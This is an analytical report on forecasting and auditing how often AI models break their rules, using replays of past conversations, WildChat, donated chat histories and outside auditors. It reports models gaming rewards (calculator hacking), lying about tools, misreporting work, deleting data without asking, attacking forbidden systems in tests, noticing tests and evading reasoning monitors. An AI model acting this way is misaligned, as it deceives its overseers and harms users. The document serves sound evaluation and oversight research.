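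The tests compare the average loss of two sets of forecasts across categories. If neither set were better, each category's difference in loss would be equally likely to favour either one. The *p*-value is the share of possible combinations of signs for which the average difference favours the simulation at least as strongly as it does in the real data. Nine categories give 512 combinations, so if 24 of them meet that condition, the *p*-value is 0.047.

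The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and they had copied GPT-5.2's live rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7.

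| Version of the forecasts | *p*-value against GPT-5.2's live rates | *p*-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with inputs corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues report the last row as their result but say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The first row contains the only forecasts that the team made before the release, and those forecasts didn't significantly beat either alternative.

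### What the forecasts got right

Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5×. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because GPT-5.2's old live rates predict GPT-5.4's about as well as the simulation does. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, with a median error of about 1.5× for both. Some categories are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome.

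The simulation was more useful where something changed. The table gives rates per 100,000 assistant turns for some of the categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
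| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The best result was for lying about tools, where the live rate tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and in 8 of them the simulation's forecast had a smaller multiplicative error than the old live rate. The same was true in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. One would expect this, because the simulation has errors of its own and the old rate is already close to the new one when little has changed.

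The *p*-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the simulation adds nothing, because the result depends so heavily on three categories that the test was unlikely to settle whether it helps. The loss on fabricated facts and the gain on lying about tools are larger than the differences in any other category, and they almost cancel out. Most of the remaining disadvantage comes from calculator hacking.

A developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues predict this by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so a bias that affects both simulations largely cancels out. Simulated harassment rates were too low for all four models, but they could still show a rise if the shortfall stayed constant. In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts also cover, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases, compared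 with 16 for Challenging Prompts. For the 13 large changes among these, the simulation was right in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points but leaves out the failure to beat the previous model's rates. Only 4 of the 13 cases behind the figure come from GPT-5.4, and the other 9 are from the retrospective studies. The figure also depends on knowing which changes were large, which nobody knows before a release.

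According to the published rates, the simulation forecast a large change 12 times and got the direction right in 10. One of the two misses was serious, because the simulated rate of violent wrongdoing fell by more than half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 while the live rate rose by about a quarter. The record is still good enough to make a forecast of a large rise worth investigating before a release.

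### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used the browser tool to do arithmetic while appearing to search the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, meaning that the model earns a high score in training without doing what the developer intended. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest OpenAI's study found for any misaligned behaviour.

An audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed this behaviour before release. In a replay, the candidate model generates the responses itself, so its new behaviours appear in them. Searching old conversations would not have helped, because the behaviour was new with GPT-5.1.

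A related experiment suggests that rarer or subtler behaviour would be easier to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates misaligned actions by coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4. To imitate an unknown kind of failure, OpenAI tested the monitor on human-labelled examples after removing most or all of the description of each example's category from its prompt. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly looked at levels 3 and 4, so they would have missed most of these cases. OpenAI was therefore developing further checks to find unusual cases at levels 1 and 2.

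By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was a known category with its own judge, and only its rate was uncertain. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, down from 11.0 in GPT-5.2's live traffic, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared when it had tripled. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the replay used about 200,000 conversations, it found about 3 cases, while the live rate would have produced about 70. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

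### Unfaithful replays and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own live traffic. Writing *S*(old) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, *S*(own) for its simulated rate on its own, and *L* for its live rate,

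*S*(old) / *L* = [*S*(old) / *S*(own)] × [*S*(own) / *L*]

The first ratio on the right compares two replays by the same model in the same software, so it measures the effect of different prefixes. The second compares a replay with live use of the same model, using prefixes from the same traffic, so it measures how faithful the replay is.

Unfaithful replay caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so replay must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21× error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may have had the largest error because it depends on how the browser tool behaves, though they haven't established this.

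The two errors can also cancel each other. If an unfaithful replay halves the rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by luck. A good forecast in one category is therefore weak evidence that the simulation will work for the next model.

Some of the apparent error is chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how to allow for this. If a replay and live traffic have the same true rate, about 90% of the measured errors should be smaller than

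exp(1.645 × √(1/*K*₁ + 1/*K*₂))

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of violations in the two samples. With 100 violations in each, chance alone should seldom produce an error above 1.26×. With 5 in each, it can easily produce one of 2.8×. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content, mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour the median was 1.5×, and several categories had errors too large for chance to explain.

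OpenAI presents it as good news that replay errors dominate, because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the published breakdown covers only GPT-5.4, and the rates for GPT-5.2 suggest a different pattern. When GPT-5.2 was replayed on GPT-5.1's conversations, its simulated rate of violent wrongdoing was 6.2 per 100,000. On what appear to be its own conversations, the rate was 26.2, close to the live rate of 24.9. For sexual content, the simulated rates were 37.8 and 100.3, and the live rate was 88.7. In these two categories the replay was fairly faithful, and most of the error came from using prefixes from the older model's conversations.

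Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long stretch of past traffic, and later concluded that using only the most recent part might have been better. More recent prefixes would reflect gradual changes in how people use ChatGPT, but not changes that the new model itself causes.

### What old conversations leave out

In each replay, the candidate model writes only one response. The old model wrote the earlier assistant turns, and the user never replies to the candidate. A replay can therefore miss problems that build up gradually. If the candidate is slightly warmer than the old model, users may confide in it more over several weeks and come to depend on it, but replaying the old model's conversations won't show that.

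Comparing old and new prefixes gives some idea of how much this matters. GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier answers and the users' reactions to them, so any effect of these on the next response is part of the prefix error. That error was at most about 2.5×, which is substantial but much smaller than the largest replay errors. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, which requires a model to play the user. The model's replies may differ from those of real users.

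New capabilities could cause larger errors. Suppose a candidate can do a task that its predecessor couldn't, and this task comes to make up 10% of its traffic. If the candidate breaks a rule five times as often there as elsewhere, its overall rate will be 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times what a replay of old conversations would give. If a certain failure can occur only in the new task, the replay estimate for that failure will be zero. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden leap in capabilities.

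A replay is also as likely as any other random sample to miss a very rare catastrophe. A developer therefore still needs tests that deliberately provoke rare, severe failures, even though those tests are of little use for estimating how often such failures occur.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text of the conversation, but replaying a coding agent's session also requires files, servers and network services, which may have changed since the original session. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets.

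Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the result of each tool call the candidate made. They tested the approach on their roughly 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as both the original agent and the simulator.

The simulator had four sources. The original session let it return the same result when the candidate made the same call. These results included errors such as a service being down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The simulator also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could actually run commands. The other two sources were a searchable database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

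To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% with all of them. If the model guesses at random except when it detects a giveaway, this rate is (1 − *g*)/2, where *g* is the share of pairs with a giveaway it detects. By this formula, *g* fell from about 77% to 1%.

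This result is impressive, but it depends on the judge, and a stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The researchers also refined the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a judge not used in that process would have been a harder test. Even if the overall score is very good, there could be problems in the small share of sessions where severe misbehaviour occurs.

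A more direct check compares violation rates in the replay with known rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in its real sessions ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). This supports the method for common, mild misbehaviour, but less strongly for severe cases, which are so rare that the error bars will be wide.

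### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI still publishes results from these replays but has rarely checked them against what happened after release. The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would break the harassment rule, not counting the effect of any filters outside the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It also suspected that a forecast rise in fabricated facts was partly an artefact, because removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in that category.

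Three months later, OpenAI said it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much that the new live measurements were not comparable with the old estimates. The effect on the numbers may be large. The forecast for harassment was 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 but only 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and nobody can tell from the two cards how much of the difference is real. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. To do so, it would have to keep the old measurement procedure long enough to apply it to live traffic, even after developing a better one.

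For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations instead of relying on absolute rates. It had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replay GPT-5.5's conversations, and found about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and poor responses to signs of mental illness fell by about 40%. Among misaligned behaviours, misrepresenting completed work fell by about 30% and concealing uncertainty by 10%. Only these changes passed a significance test at a threshold of 0.1. OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories at once, so one or two of them could easily be due to chance.

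The forecast for sexual content conflicts with the Challenging Prompts test, where the share of acceptable responses barely changed, from 94.4% for GPT-5.5 to 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Live data could show which was right. OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 simulation. Given the 21× error for GPT-5.4, that result is encouraging only if the improved replay now reproduces the behaviour in models that have it.

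The replays of coding sessions have come closer to being checked against real use. OpenAI's simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. A user would probably not expect these actions and would strongly object to them. One example is deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases similar in size when it monitored employees' use of the model. However, it gives no figures for that comparison, and some of the replayed prefixes came from sessions with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

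In the replayed coding sessions, *GPT-5.5* had also shown slightly more misaligned behaviour than its predecessor, nearly all of it mild. For example, it treated existing work as its own and took action when the user had only asked a question. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, acknowledges that this may reflect a greater willingness to act, but still regards it as backsliding.

The most recent of these replays is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose safety and alignment sections contain no forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than the one on one of OpenAI's adversarial tests, where Sol attacked forbidden systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra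 in none. The replay better indicates how much employees would notice the improvement, because it uses ordinary tasks.

Astra's replays were less convincing than those in the original study. The simulated ending won 42.6% of comparisons, which by the earlier formula means a noticeable giveaway in about 15% of pairs. This may be because the new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stronger, rather than because the simulator was worse. Astra's reasoning also showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. A participant in a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger such suspicions in both real and simulated sessions.

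When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes stated awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't rule out unstated suspicion. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour. Astra may therefore have fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less of the same misbehaviour.

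This problem may be growing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. Checking forecasts against live traffic would not reveal these missed violations, because the judge would miss the same kinds in both.

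## Checks by people outside the company

Outsiders could check a developer's figures with their own judge, but they would need conversations that the developer holds. The developer also writes the rules, runs its own judge and chooses which results to publish. Each of these gives it a way to lower the published violation rate without improving the model, for example by leaving out the product where violations are most common.

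Developers cite privacy as their reason for not sharing conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, explains that companies usually can't share users' conversations with researchers, safety organisations or one another. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it also described privacy as a crucial obstacle to learning how people use its models.

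Critics object that outsiders have to take the company's word for what it reports. The journalist Eileen Guo writes in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain AI companies release only the data they want people to see. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told her that there is no independent source to corroborate that data. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations with AI.

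Privacy is a strong reason to withhold transcripts, but a weak reason to withhold violation counts, sample sizes or a judge's error rates. Even if a developer published all those figures, outsiders could not reproduce them without conversations of their own or access to the developer's.

### WildChat and who is missing from it

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered it by running two free chatbots from April 2023 to May 2024, one using GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. They hosted both on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Users needed no account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a second window that their data could be published. The researchers removed personal details such as names and phone numbers, then released 1,039,785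 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

These users were not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues think most of them had links to the IT community, and that sharing the address on Reddit brought in more users from particular forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service with accounts. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.5% of user turns and 6.6% of chatbot turns as toxic, and most of the toxic user turns were sexual. A few people can produce much of this material. For example, 211 users sent one popular jailbreak prompt (text meant to make the model ignore its rules) 3,903 times.

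On the other hand, people who didn't want strangers to read about their illness, marriage or employer had a good reason to leave at the consent screen. WildChat therefore probably contains too many sensitive conversations of some kinds and too few of others, and no single correction factor would fix both.

WildChat is also old. Its replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so labelling them gives failure rates for models that ChatGPT has since replaced. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) labels 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding those marked adversarial or explicit. This exclusion suits a study of everyday failures, but it would remove many of the violations that a developer tracks.

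A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the daily numbers of conversations and addresses late in the period. This activity was largely not real conversation, so the paper's analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of it.

### How well WildChat predicts live rates

An outsider can measure a current model by having it replay WildChat conversations. OpenAI can check whether this works for its own models because it knows their live rates. In June 2026 it reported results from about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, replayed with each model. Williams and colleagues cover GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Sheahan and Carroll add GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o3, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

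| Measure | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Error of WildChat forecasts | 2.44× on average | 95% within 1.04 orders of magnitude |
| Compared with private conversations | 1.75× on average for recent ones | Errors 1.86 times as large as with the model's own |
| Comparing models | Right about which of two was better in 63.9% of cases | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within a category |
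| Error for misaligned behaviour, judge sees reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Error for misaligned behaviour, judge doesn't see reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

An error of 1.04 orders of magnitude is a factor of 11, so if a WildChat replay gives a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, the live rate will usually lie between about 1 and 110. WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates across Sheahan and Carroll's models and categories. OpenAI's forecasts from private conversations had a correlation of 0.91 with live rates, but covered only three of the models.

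Researchers can use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but usually not to show that a model has improved by a third. They can also use it to find faults specific to a new model. For example, calculator hacking was about as common in GPT-5.1's answers to WildChat prompts as in its live traffic.

Part of the error is due to chance. At GPT-5.4's live rate of self-harm violations, even a perfect replay of 100,000 conversations would contain only about four violations. With so few, chance alone would produce an error above 2.4× about one time in ten, by the formula in the previous section. An outsider could reduce this part of the error by replaying more of WildChat's million conversations.

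OpenAI gives its judge the model's full reasoning when checking for misaligned behaviour, but outsiders usually can't do this. Hiding the reasoning increased the average error only moderately in both analyses, and Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, since the judge has to decide whether the model was less sure than it sounded.

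The forecasts were much worse for behaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That figure must be a different kind of average from the 3.6× in the table. A multiplicative error can't be below 1×, so a gap that large in six categories would push the overall average far above 3.6×. A few extreme cases may dominate the 37× figure. A likelihood-based measure also showed significantly larger errors in these categories, so the weakness is real, though its size is unclear.

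WildChat has few conversations in which such failures could arise. In OpenAI's sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The live rates in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, so the test can't show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of a coding agent such as Codex.

An outsider who repeats this exercise should expect larger errors than OpenAI had. OpenAI generated the responses with the full set of safeguards from its live product, while an outsider normally uses a model through its API, without ChatGPT's standing instructions and filters. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to run the same check on their own live traffic, which outsiders cannot do.

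### Comparing models from different laboratories

Anyone can send WildChat prompts to any public model, so the collection allows comparisons that private logs do not. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 of the prompts. They then had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any answer containing something it judged misaligned. They gave it no list of rules, because laboratories differ on what is acceptable. The result is the share of answers GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged, which is not a violation rate under any company's specification.

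They compared the resulting order with one from Petri, Anthropic's audit tool, which generates artificial multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining human oversight. For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

The agreement is surprisingly close for two such different tests, and Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary prompts may reveal a general tendency to behave well that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, the agreement is little evidence that WildChat measures dangerous behaviour, and Petri's overall score may not isolate it either.

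Progress over time could also account for much of the correlation. Newer models do better on both tests, so both rankings run roughly from oldest to newest. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter check. Some models may also be matched incorrectly, because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of unlabelled models on the Petri chart from their release dates.

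Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as the judge, may have favoured other OpenAI models. When they used o3 instead, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Repeating the comparison with judges from Anthropic and Google would be more informative, and an outsider could do it without anyone's permission.

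### Donated conversations and user panels

Users can often get the transcripts that companies will not give to researchers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT users can obtain their conversations this way. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people from the recruitment site Prolific to request their histories and donate them. The donors supplied about 138,000 conversations with 826,000 responses, dating from December 2022 to January 2026.

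Most donors had presumably written their messages before they heard of the study, so the prospect of being observed was less likely to affect what they wrote than in WildChat. The donated conversations were also longer, averaging 6.0 turns against 2.6 for a group of similarly regular users in WildChat-4.8M, which makes them better for studying failures that build up gradually. Karnam and colleagues studied how people use ChatGPT and did not estimate violation rates.

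Their data would give a less precise rate than the same number of independent responses, because each donor contributed about 2,750 of them. Even if the correlation between two responses to the same user were only 0.001, the design effect would be about 3.8, and the data would be only as precise as roughly 220,000 independent responses. The responses also come from a series of models over three years, so the number for any one model is much smaller. For a rare violation, recruiting more donors would help far more than collecting longer histories from the same ones.

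Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, measured failures in donated conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their histories and give their age and gender. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 concerned health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of answers from 1 to 7, so that no OpenAI model would score OpenAI's answers. A conversation counted as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or less. The high-risk share of health conversations ranged from 20.6% to 26.3% across the four countries.

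These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's much lower live rates because they measure something different. An answer that scores 3 is "somewhat unsafe" on a general rubric but may not break a rule of the Model Spec. Each conversation receives the score of its worst answer, and the denominator contains only health conversations. High-risk health conversations make up about 1.7% of everything the panel donated.

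To validate the judge, one author read 400 conversations and could name a concrete failure in each of the 128 that the judge had labelled high-risk, but this check could not measure how many risky answers the judge had missed. The panel consisted of crowdsourcing-site users willing to share their histories for money, so it doesn't represent the populations of the four countries.

The panel did allow one measurement that a random sample of separate conversations cannot support. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella built a profile of each user from earlier conversations and had the judge rescore the answers using that profile. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, the judge rated fitness advice fairly safe until the profile included the user's medical conditions. A judge given only one conversation would miss these cases. ChatGPT may not have had all of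 that history when it answered, so not every such case is necessarily the model's fault.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the high-risk rate rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Newer models may give riskier advice, or people may have asked them harder questions and had longer conversations, which have more chances of containing a bad answer. Giving several models the same donated questions would distinguish between these explanations.

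### Auditors with access inside the company

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, company computers, office space and the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

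OpenAI has similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive source code, training and evaluation data, unreleased versions of models, and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

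Access of this kind lets auditors investigate whether a fall in the measured rate reflects better behaviour. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. It argued that settling this takes deep access to the company's internal systems, so a traditional test before release can't do it.

An auditor could best check a live violation rate by drawing its own random sample of live traffic and labelling it with its own judge. Suppose a developer reports fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 turns. An auditor who accurately labels 20,000 random turns should find about 64 with fabricated facts, and a count below 49 or above 80 would cast doubt on the claim. But METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, and the resources ITPro lists for OpenAI's assessors do not include users' conversations.

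Anthropic has let outsiders study its conversations only through its aggregate analysis tool, in the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. The pilot covered free, Pro and Max accounts but no Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic published the aggregate data from each project, so others can reanalyse the results but can't check the labels they are based on.

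Auditors also depend on the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. An auditor that relies on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the contract guarantees the auditor's freedom to publish.

### What published rates allow outsiders to check

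A developer can also publish its rates and the method behind them without giving anyone access. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. They reported live rates by category, the approximate sample size and the measurement period, and they preregistered their forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Readers can use this to calculate confidence intervals, compare the forecasts with simpler alternatives and see where the researchers changed their inputs.

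Readers have to take the labels on trust. Williams and colleagues describe their judges as validated but possibly imperfect, and a false positive rate of 2 per 100,000 would account for more than half of the reported self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000. Outsiders could test a published judge prompt on WildChat or donated conversations by reading the responses and counting the judge's mistakes. Its error rates would not be exactly the same on live traffic, but the test would probably reveal a serious fault.

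### What law and voluntary commitments require

Neither the EU's main digital laws nor AI companies' commitments to the White House require a developer to publish a violation rate from live traffic.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so most violations of a specification would not count. The European Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself. It could use those powers to obtain a live violation rate, but the Act does not require developers to calculate one routinely or publish it.

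Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to keep monitoring their models after release, for example through user feedback and privacy-preserving logging. They also agree to give outside evaluators suitable access, though the code does not specify what that means in practice. They send detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office, but have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The code concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and does not require developers to publish how often their models flatter users, invent sources or fail in other everyday ways.

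The EU's Digital Services Act applies mainly to online platforms and search engines. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot belongs to such a service or counts as one itself, for example because it searches the web. Services that the Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the strictest duties. They must assess systemic risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Where these duties apply, a researcher might be able to estimate a violation rate independently, but the company does not have to publish one. The Act also requires companies to report error rates for automated content moderation, but those rates describe tools that act on users' content, so they can't be used as the error rates of a judge that labels a model's responses.

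Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee check that the controls work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

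The companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors will report to the board committees. The accord names no common auditor and does not require a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company runs a judge on its live traffic without estimating how many violations the judge misses, and the company would not have to publish the rate in either case.
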